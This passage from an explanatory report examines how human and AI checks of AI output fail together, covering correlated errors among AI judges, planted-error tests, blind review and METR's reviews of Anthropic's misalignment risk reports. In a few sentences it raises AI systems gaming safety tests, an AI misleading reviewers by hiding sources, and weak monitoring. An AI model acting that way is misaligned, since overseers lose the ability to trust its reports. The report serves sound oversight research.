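where n is the rate of new errors that appear because the world has changed. Let the first model be wrong 5% of the time, the catch rate be 40% and n be half a percentage point.

| Deferring share | Error rate after five new models | Long-run error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5% | 1.25% |
| 50% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 6.4% | 12.5% |
| 100% | 7.5% | keeps rising |

When half of the approvals are unchecked, the models still improve, but more slowly. When 90% are unchecked, they get worse, because new errors are added faster than people remove old ones. This arithmetic is deliberately crude, since developers also learn from tests, complaints and expert answers, and a model doesn't copy every mistake in its training data. But the errors that survive each round are the hardest for checkers to find, so the catch rate would probably fall over time.

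Computer scientists have studied a related problem, model collapse, in which a model trained repeatedly on its own outputs gradually loses the rarer cases in the original data. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar note that AI can learn safely from its own work where a computer can verify each result, as in games and formal proofs.

### An AI that learns from people who listened to it

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model a loop in which the AI learns from beliefs it has already influenced. Each person begins with an independent but imprecise estimate of some unknown number. People then repeatedly adjust their beliefs towards those of their contacts and towards the AI's answer. In each round,

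a′ = ρa + (1 − ρ)m

b′ = (1 − β) × (the average belief of a person's contacts) + βa.

Here a is the AI's answer, m is the average belief in its training data and b is one person's belief. A person with a high β relies heavily on the AI. A low ρ means the AI updates quickly, so its answer stays close to what people currently believe. Everyone eventually agrees, and the paper defines the learning gap as the distance between their shared belief and the simple average of all the original estimates.

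Consider a majority group twice the size of a minority, where people are ten times as likely to be connected to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. If everyone's estimate counted equally, the majority's would have 66.7% of the influence on the final belief. Without AI, they have 77.8%, because people hear too much from the majority. Now add an AI whose training data represents the two groups exactly in proportion to their size. By the paper's formula, the majority's influence becomes:

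| Reliance on the AI (β) | Slow updating (ρ = 0.9) | Fast updating (ρ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in both groups | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| 0.05 in the majority, 0.95 in the minority | 76.1% | 85.6% |

When both groups rely on the AI equally, it corrects most of the imbalance whether it updates quickly or slowly. When mainly the minority relies on it, fast updating makes the imbalance worse than it would be without AI. The minority replaces its own estimates with the AI's answer, and the AI keeps relearning a consensus that the majority dominates.

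A developer seldom knows exactly who relies on its AI or how people are connected. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues therefore ask whether any weighting of the training data would improve on having no AI across a wide range of cases. They prove that some range of weightings does so in all of these cases if the AI updates more slowly than a threshold speed, but essentially none does if it updates faster.

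The few people who still check an AI's work could be in the minority's position. If they begin to rely on an AI model that learns mainly from people who defer, their knowledge could disappear from the training data. The comparison is loose, because people in the theoretical model receive information only once, at the start, while a reviewer who keeps opening invoices keeps adding new information. The result is also a theorem about idealised people who average their opinions, and it uses no data on real people.

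In the model, if each AI system specialises in one topic and trains only on people with first-hand knowledge of it, beliefs on every topic end up closer to the truth than they would without AI. Replacing those systems with a single general one makes beliefs about at least one topic less accurate. The model's assumptions favour specialised systems, because each group knows one topic first-hand and relies on that topic's AI more than the other group does. A software company could try something similar by training its next coding agent only on approvals from engineers who had read the code, but it would first need to log which engineers had read it.

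## Whether AI systems can do the checking instead

The strongest objection to premise 4 is that people could safely check less if something else checked equally well, and for some kinds of work this is right. Companies already test code automatically, mathematicians use computers to check proofs, and developers increasingly have one language model review another's work. These substitutes differ in how they determine whether an output passes.

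| Check | What decides the result | How an error can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Test run | What the program does on chosen inputs | Nobody tried the input that fails, or the expected answer was wrong |
| Proof checker | Fixed rules of logic | The statement proved is not the one people meant |
| Later outcome | An event in the world | The outcome comes too late, or nobody hears of it |
| Second language model | That model's judgement | It makes the same mistake as the first |

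A language model can help with any of these checks, for example by writing the proof. Suppose engineers write a test requiring that a $50 refund reduce a $200 bill to $150. If the agent's program returns $250, it fails the test, however confident the agent was. But if the only check is a second model reading the code, the result depends on whether that model handles refunds more accurately than the first.

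### Two checkers who miss the same errors

Suppose the billing agent makes 200 errors in 10,000 changes, and two checkers each miss 20% of them. If their misses are unrelated, the second checker misses 20% of the 40 errors the first one missed, so 8 of those 200 errors, or 4%, get past both. If the checkers miss exactly the same errors, all 40 get through, as many as with one checker.

Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. If each checker misses a share m of the errors, and ρ is again the correlation, the earlier formula for two judges who are both wrong becomes

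m² + ρm(1 − m).

With m at 20% and ρ at 0.5, this is 4% + 8% = 12%, or 24 errors.

The company can't work out how many errors remain just by comparing what the two checkers found. Suppose each checker finds 160 errors, and 128 of them are the same. The second has found 80% of the first one's errors, so the company might infer that it finds 80% of all errors and that there are 200 in total. This works if the checkers' misses are unrelated. But if there are 200 errors and the misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second checker finds 144 of the first one's 160 errors, or 90%. The company would then infer that there are about 178 errors in total. The checkers have found 176 between them, so the company would expect two more, when 24 remain.

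| Correlation between misses | Errors both checkers miss | Errors the company thinks they missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 2 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 |

The more the checkers miss the same errors, the safer the system looks. Someone can discover the overlap only by learning about those errors from another source.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program and the system follows the majority of their outputs. The system should be highly reliable if the programs fail independently.

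Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities separately write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a program they had tested extensively.

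Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been 127, about a tenth as many, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. The shared faults appeared at both universities, so the students hadn't simply picked up the same bad habits from one teacher. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that testing may remove individual slips and leave common misconceptions behind.

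The tests were independent of the programmers' judgement, but 200 were too few to find rare faults reliably. One program contained a fault that caused 607 failures in the million runs. A program with only that fault would pass 200 random tests about 89% of the time.

Some advocates of N-version programming disputed the findings, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper covers a single small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and the researchers accept in it that several versions may still be more reliable than one. Showing that they are reliable enough is harder. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence for software that must almost never fail.

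*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI, using five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different coding tools, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the agents made the same mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

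Voting still reduced failures. The average program failed on 387 of the million inputs, while the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed on 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419. A majority vote can correct for one unusually bad program, but not for a mistake that two of the three programs share.

### When one language model judges another

Language models have more in common than the students did, since developers train them on overlapping text using similar methods. Two studies from 2025 found that stronger models make mistakes that are more alike.

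Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models. Accurate models often agree just because they are usually right, so the researchers corrected for this. For example, two models that are each right on 90% of questions would by chance both be right on 81% and both be wrong on 1%, which makes 82%. If the actual total is 91%, halfway between 82% and 100%, they score 0.5. The researchers' own measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer. Among models from different developers, more capable models overlapped more.

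They also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked a smaller Qwen model's answers right 71% of the time and a Llama model's 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined questions that two models both got wrong. On one leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, pairs of models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. A Google model and one from another company, Writer, did so 99.9% of the time, although neither company had announced any connection between them. Models' errors were more alike when the models shared a developer, and also when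 they were more accurate. Kim and colleagues also show that a model that judges other models' answers by its own will mark a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one, so it overrates models weaker than itself.

Both studies relied largely on multiple-choice questions and on models that are now old. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three much newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on choosing the better of two responses. The models were right 91–93% of the time on one dataset, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two judges are each right 92% of the time, that correlation means both are wrong on 4.8% of items, so the second judge catches only about 40% of the first one's errors.

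The cause is unclear. The correlation on that dataset hardly changed when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult each item was for smaller models. They also trained three small models with reinforcement learning to test whether such training makes errors more alike, and the correlation fell slightly.

A catch rate of 40% may still be much better than what people achieve in practice. If engineers check a tenth of an agent's changes and catch 40% of the errors in those, they catch 4% of all errors. A second model that read every change with the same catch rate would catch ten times as many, and boredom would not lower its catch rate. This is a good reason to use AI reviewers. But both models would miss the errors that remain, and the company would see only that both had approved the changes. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence in this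 way.

Adding more models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they provide about as much information as

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this is 2.18. However many similar judges joined, it would never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, when independence predicts fewer than one. Even when they were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

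The corresponding figures for human annotators on Kohli's three datasets were between 4.0 and 5.8, which suggests that people's errors overlap less. But the answer counted as correct was whichever one most of 100 people had chosen. This probably favours the humans, because a reading shared by most people can't be counted as an error, but one shared by most models can.

Shi and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using datasets with more reliable answers. They found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of unaided people and a model, and 0.60 between the errors of two models. If each judge were wrong on 20% of items, a person and a model would both be wrong on 10.6% of items, while two models would both be wrong on 13.6%. A person is therefore a more independent check on a model than another model is, though still far from fully independent.

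Small models can also add variety. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the correlation between a leading model's errors and a small model's averaged only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But a simple majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest models alone. The small models added different information but also many more mistakes, which a simple vote did not filter out.

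To know how far to trust an AI judge, a developer needs some cases with known answers, which often come from people. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that AI judgements corrected with human labels can, in some circumstances, give more precise results than human labels alone. However, Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if the judge is no more capable than the model it judges, such corrections can at most halve the number of known answers needed, so an evaluation that needs 1,000 human labels would still need at least 500. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) accepts that AI ratings may replace human ones when little is at stake, but notes that expert judgement remains the standard in areas such as safety assessment.

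Sometimes a model supplies the known answers too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues against relying on AI judgement, but a model supplied the reference labels for 39 of the 54 directories in its own benchmark, after calibration against human labels. The paper acknowledges this and explains that the alternative was to have no benchmark.

### A screening programme that learns what it missed

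Breast cancer screening provides the best evidence that AI can safely replace some human checks. In much of Europe, two radiologists read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading supported by AI. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists look for signs of cancer.

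| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

In a trial described in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. The groups differed in how many cancers were found between screenings. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial gives good evidence that the system using AI was not much worse on this measure.

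A radiologist still read every examination, and the AI removed the second reading only where cancer seemed less likely. That second reading may have caught fewer extra cancers than one would expect, because radiologists also tend to miss the same cancers. In a Danish screening programme described in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the first reader detected 63.7% of cancers, and two readers with a procedure for settling disagreements detected 73.9%. If two equally good readers had unrelated misses, at least one of them would have spotted about 87% of cancers, although some of those might have been dismissed when the readers settled disagreements.

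The AI missed some of the cancers that radiologists had missed, but it flagged others. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the version used in the trial on past examinations. That version gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and to 45.0% of those missed at screening and diagnosed before the next one. The second figure may be lower partly because some of those cancers were not yet visible at the time of screening.

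Researchers could measure all this because most of the errors came to light later. Biopsies confirmed the cancers that doctors suspected, and many of those that both the AI and the radiologists missed caused symptoms within two years. Researchers could therefore count the errors that got past every checker. The software company in the earlier example could not, because a customer whom a billing program overcharges by a few cents may never notice. If a later version of the AI got worse, a screening programme that kept these records could detect this, though perhaps not for two years.

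The trial didn't measure how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes. They may have deferred to the AI, as radiologists did in the German experiment with planted errors, while its accuracy more than made up for their deference. For patients, the total number of cancers found matters more than who caught which mistakes. The review of ten years of studies also describes a trial in which one radiologist working with AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists. AI alone was no worse than two radiologists in that trial, within the margin the researchers had set. Screening could probably rely even less on human reading, as long as someone keeps recording what happens to the women.

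### What a proof proves

A computer-checked proof can remove even more human work. In a language such as Lean, a mathematician writes a statement in precise symbols, and a person or an AI then writes a proof of it. A small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The proof may run to many thousands of lines that nobody has read. If the AI makes a mistake in its reasoning, the checker rejects the proof, even if many other models would have made the same mistake. AI systems now produce proofs of research-level mathematics that pass this check.

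A proof checker such as Lean can't detect whether the formal statement is the one people meant to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone forgets to write "positive", zero is allowed and the statement is false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. An AI could disprove it in a line, and the checker would correctly accept the disproof. Other mistakes are harder to see. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 using the counting numbers gives 0, because that number system has no negatives, so a formula can look right to a mathematician but mean something else.

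Somebody has to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, and confirm that they match what people meant. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, and it takes no longer when the proof is longer. For famous theorems, many mathematicians know what the statement should be and can check with one another.

Software is harder because people often haven't decided exactly what they want. A proof that a billing program never overcharges a customer would also hold for a program that never charges anyone. A complete description has to cover refunds, cancelled memberships, tax and rounding, and may end up as long as the program. Many questions in oversight, such as whether an AI's message was deceptive, have no agreed formal statement.

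Even carefully written requirements can be ambiguous. Knight and Leveson rewrote the requirements for their missile program after an earlier experiment had revealed ambiguities, and they believed that none of the shared faults they studied came from unclear wording. Forty years later, Ron and colleagues found that two of the conditions could still be read in two ways, depending on which side of an angle the program measured. The readings are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers once the program rounds its numbers. Writing the requirements formally would have meant choosing one reading, and a proof checker would have accepted a program that correctly implemented whichever reading was chosen.

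## Ways to keep human checks independent

Even where AI does most of the checking, people still do some of it. A company can make their checks more useful by having them review more outputs or by making each check depend less on the AI.

These two aims can conflict. The engineers who checked a tenth of an agent's changes caught 4% of all its errors. If they checked twice as many changes just as carefully, they would catch 8%. But if they made time for the extra checks by reading the agent's summary instead of the code, and this halved the share of errors they caught in the changes they checked, they would still catch only 4% of all errors.

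| Measure | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Makes each check more independent |
| Seeing evidence without the AI's verdict | Makes each check more independent |
| Planted errors | Encourage people to check more, and measure what they catch |
| Blind second review of a random sample | Adds checks that don't depend on the first reviewer |
| Regular work without AI | Preserves the skill that checks require |
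| Outside review | Adds checks that depend less on the developer |

### Judging first

The simplest way to stop an AI's answer from influencing a reviewer is to have the reviewer answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two related methods in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These participants followed wrong advice less often than people who got the advice and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced over-reliance, and people who enjoy demanding thought benefited more than others.

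Making people ask for the AI's advice is probably the weakest of the three methods when asking is easy. In most of Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, participants saw the AI's answer only if they asked for it, and they usually asked.

The answer a reviewer gives before seeing the AI's is useful even if the reviewer later changes it. In the study by Shi and colleagues, unaided committees corrected many more of a model's errors than committees that saw its suggestions. A company that records reviewers' answers both before and after they see the AI's keeps the more independent judgement and can count how often people give up a right answer for a wrong one.

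Before an agent writes code, an engineer can write down what the code should do, for example that a refund should cancel an equal charge, and then test whether the finished code does it. This might have helped the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, who mostly checked the wrong things, though the study didn't test this approach.

The method takes more time, because the reviewer does some of the work that the AI was meant to save. It fails when reviewers enter a placeholder, such as "no problem found", just to reveal the AI's answer. A company can spot this when a reviewer almost never objects in their first answers.

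### Evidence without a verdict

An AI can also help a reviewer find relevant facts without giving its own conclusion. The most detailed test of this is Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). Participants fact-checked 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot had written for real users. Specially trained raters had already established which sentences were accurate.

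The researchers built an AI fact-checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict. The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while 475 unaided people were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

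On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers therefore gave those sentences to people and let the AI decide the rest, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

They then tested what people should see when judging the difficult sentences by comparing ten separate groups of about 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of the groups.

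| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. People who saw the full output did better overall than the unaided group, but they caught far fewer of the AI's errors. The quotations were the only help that improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences rose to 91.3% when more people judged each sentence with the quotations and the majority decided. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since people from the earlier rounds could take part again.

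One group saw an argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. Seeing both should force people to think, and this group did not over-rely on the AI. But they were right only 64.9% of the time, no better than people without help. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the text because there was so much of it.

Warnings did not prevent over-reliance. The researchers told participants in several places that the AI could be misleading, but people who saw its full output still followed it when it was wrong. Some participants could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct, but this did not reduce over-reliance either. By contrast, the small payments in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments had helped somewhat.

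In a later round, when the participants had more practice, the quotations no longer helped. Unaided individuals judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, and showing people the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than working alone. A company would have to keep testing whether its form of assistance still helps its own reviewers.

Most of the remaining errors were in sentences that nobody checked. By the paper's figures, the AI made about 236 errors, about 111 of them in the 280 difficult sentences and the other 125 in the 1,638 sentences it decided alone. Better assistance could not have helped people catch those 125 errors, because people never saw them.

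The quotations are also only partly independent of the AI. Software confirmed that each one appeared word for word in the search results, but the AI chose which to show. An AI could still mislead a careful reader by overlooking or hiding the decisive source.

Showing several possible answers is a weaker version of the same idea. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people an AI's two most likely answers to questions on which its confidence was low. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's alone. The improvement was 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. Shi and colleagues showed people three answers without the AI's ranking and found that they seldom picked the right one when the AI had not ranked it first. On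 one dataset about deception, they picked it in only 11% of such cases.

### Planted errors

At many airports, software sometimes adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When the screener flags it or lets it pass, the system reveals that the weapon was not real and records the result. This gives screeners a reason to keep looking and lets the airport measure how often they spot weapons.

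The same method would help the manager who saw objections to an agent's changes fall from 20 to 10 per 1,000 and couldn't tell why. Suppose the reviewers had been catching 40% of planted errors. If they still catch 40%, the agent has probably improved. If they now catch 20%, they are checking less or checking worse. The manager can also estimate the agent's error rate by dividing the objection rate by the share of planted errors caught. In the second case, the estimate is 5% both before the drop (2%/40%) and after it (1%/20%), so the agent has not improved.

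Planting errors to test reviewers works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. If reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors but 40% of the real ones, the manager will estimate that the agent makes half as many errors as it actually does. The people or programs that plant errors choose kinds they already know about, so the planted errors are likely to leave out kinds that nobody has thought of.

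Planted errors might also help people find real ones. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's experiment, people found a larger share of the tools when tools were more common. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in 10,000 changes, and the company adds 1,000 faulty changes, so that a tenth of all the changes are wrong. If code reviewers behaved like the people in that experiment, they would catch 84 of the real errors instead of 70. Checking the added changes at $5 each would cost $5,000, or about $357 for each of the 14 extra catches, much less than the $20,000 of harm assumed earlier. The reviewers would probably also reject more good changes, because they would expect more faults.

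In later experiments, Wolfe's group found that a less demanding method also helped. After short practice sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback, people were less likely to miss rare targets.

Someone has to remove a planted fault from a billing system before it reaches customers, unlike an airport's fake weapon, which disappears when the screener responds. The method also fails if reviewers learn to recognise the planted faults. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, recommend tests of this kind for the people who evaluate AI systems. They suggest borrowing the proficiency tests that forensic laboratories use and hiding them among routine cases where possible, to see whether evaluators work as well when they don't know they are being tested.

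### A blind second look

In a blind second review, another person examines an output without knowing what the AI or the first reviewer concluded. Choosing the outputs at random matters because people otherwise re-examine the ones that look suspicious and miss errors that the AI stated confidently.

The blinding is easy to spoil by accident. If the sample contains only approved changes, the second reviewer knows that a colleague approved each one and may defer to that colleague. Mixing in some rejected changes prevents this.

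The second reviewer will also miss errors. Suppose 1,000 approved changes contain 32 errors and she catches 40% of them, or about 13. Unless the company knows her catch rate, it will think its approvals are much safer than they are. It can estimate that rate by planting errors and counting how many she finds, then divide 13 by 40% to get a total of about 32. This estimate will be too low if real errors are harder to find than planted ones.

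Kalkar and colleagues want AI evaluations to be re-examined by a body similar to the US public board that inspects the work of firms that audit listed companies. It would choose some evaluations at random, some because the stakes are high and some because of credible complaints. If a conclusion lacked support, the evaluator would have to redo the analysis at its own expense.

Checking a random sample costs much less than checking everything. If a second check costs $5 and is done on 5% of changes, it adds an average of 25 cents per change. The sample catches few errors and is mainly useful for estimating how many get through.

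### Days without AI

Having reviewers regularly work without AI is meant to preserve their ability to check its output. For a similar reason, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly by hand more often.

There is little evidence that alternating between working with and without AI protects people's unaided performance. The Polish doctors in Budzyń and colleagues' study already worked without the AI regularly, and their detection rate in unaided examinations still fell. A change in patients may explain the drop, but the result doesn't support the idea that alternating helps. Jain and colleagues' results are more encouraging about practice in general. Unaided raters became considerably more accurate over the rounds, although many had also practised with assistance.

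Days without AI also put patients at risk. If AI raises the share of colonoscopies that find an adenoma by 8 percentage points, as the meta-analysis of 20 trials suggests, about eight more patients in every 100 would leave with an undetected adenoma on those days. Doctors could instead practise on recordings of past examinations, which would put no patient at risk and show whether their skill was slipping. But this wouldn't maintain some skills, such as steering the camera.

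### What METR could establish about Anthropic

All these measures leave the company in charge of its own checks. Outside review is meant to make those checks less dependent on the company, and METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports shows how far it can do this.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals the company did not intend. It reasoned that the models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from some kinds of misalignment. The report also included Claude's review of the risk assessment, which is not independent evidence about whether Claude models are safe.

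In METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They did not think the evidence on safeguards and alignment training came close to ruling out misalignment. The models' limited capabilities are therefore the main reason for reassurance, and that reason will weaken as capabilities grow.

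The reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider without that access would have overestimated the monitoring.

But the internal report was all they had from Anthropic for this review. They could judge whether its evidence supported its conclusions, but could not inspect the company's systems to see whether the report had left anything out. They also doubted that the methods in use would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of safety, just as an engineer's approval is weak evidence if the engineer would probably have approved a faulty change too.

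Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions while the company was checking the text. Readers can be fairly confident about this review, but the same terms could have prevented a more damaging one from being published.

An earlier review shows how much an outsider's own evidence can add. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little risk of a catastrophe from automating research. METR found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and it thought the survey was too small and too coarse to show much. It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the company's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests and the absence of public reports to the contrary suggested that the model could not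 do such research.

METR had much more access for two more reports in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the risk from the models covered was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In the accompanying assessment of AI's effect on research, most of the strongest evidence was confidential. METR could tell readers when a removal affected its findings, and it published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even with the data, METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of it.

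Better access therefore doesn't solve the problem that *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes. Companies rarely make claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI would try to escape human control. A model may do well on a safety test because it learned in training to pass such tests. Cotra wants companies to publish more of their evidence, so that standards don't rest on private judgement.

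### Who appoints and pays the reviewer

Anthropic's reviewers worked on terms the company had agreed to. Kalkar and colleagues propose independent verification organisations that would not depend on such agreement. These licensed bodies would test whether an AI system meets set requirements for a particular use.

The paper's warning about funding is the market for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could switch agencies if they didn't like the result. Under the proposal, AI companies would instead have to pay into a common fund. A separate administrator would choose the evaluator and pay it for completing stages of the work, regardless of its findings. A company could object that an evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, but it couldn't pick a lenient one. Evaluators couldn't sell the company advice on fixing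 the problems they found.

To secure access, the evaluator would write a plan before testing began, stating its question and the evidence it needed. If the company refused to provide something, an arbitrator would settle the dispute. The evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company would gain nothing by withholding evidence. The paper cites Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside developer for data about its automated system and failed to give the state's auditors complete and timely information.

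To control who is appointed, a separate body would license each evaluator for specific kinds of work and could withdraw the licence. But licensing doesn't guarantee that evaluators will make different mistakes. Kalkar and colleagues note that there are few qualified evaluators, and that many share social circles and ideas about AI risk with the developers' staff. Two evaluators with the same assumptions could overlook the same danger, even if neither had a financial reason to.

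All four authors are affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they may have an interest in a larger market for evaluation. They acknowledge that many of the bodies in their design don't exist. The laws passed so far are much more modest. California created a system for licensing evaluators in September 2026 but doesn't require any company to use one. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced AI to have yearly independent audits, but only for catastrophic risks.

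### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The oversight measures should suit the system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it.

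Article 14 gives reviewers the means to reject an AI's output, but it sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't require anyone to measure one. It addresses automation bias through awareness, and Jain and colleagues' experiments with repeated warnings suggest that awareness alone does little. A company could train its staff about automation bias, give them a button to override the system, and still have reviewers who approve everything.

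The Article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This resembles a second review, though the Article doesn't explicitly require the second person to be unaware of the first one's decision.

Under the Act's original timetable, these rules would have applied to uses such as hiring from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Companies should check the current timetable rather than rely on the 2024 text.

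### When people work around the checks

Checks that apply to everything slow people down, and people will find ways around them. Reading 1,000 changes properly, at 20 minutes each, takes 333 hours. If a company demands this without giving engineers the time, they will write placeholder answers or paste the code into a chatbot and copy its verdict. Extra confirmation boxes can add to approval fatigue.

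The objection is weaker when the measures cover only some of the work. Properly reading a random 5% of those changes would take about 17 hours. Engineers could form their own judgment first on that sample and on changes that could do serious damage, and accept draft emails and minor page layout changes without this step.

Planted errors make workarounds easier to detect. A reviewer who fills the log with placeholders will catch none of the errors, however complete the log looks. A reviewer who relies on a chatbot will catch only the errors the chatbot recognises, so the company should include some that AI systems tend to miss. But if managers reward engineers only for how many changes they approve, the tests will show that engineers are skipping checks but give them no reason to stop.

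## How much independent checking must remain

Checking 1% of an AI's outputs may be plenty or far too little, depending on what the checks are for. A company might check outputs to measure how often the AI is wrong, to stop individual errors from reaching customers, or to help a developer choose which outputs to reinforce in training. To illustrate how much checking each purpose takes, this report uses its own simple model, built from standard sampling formulas.

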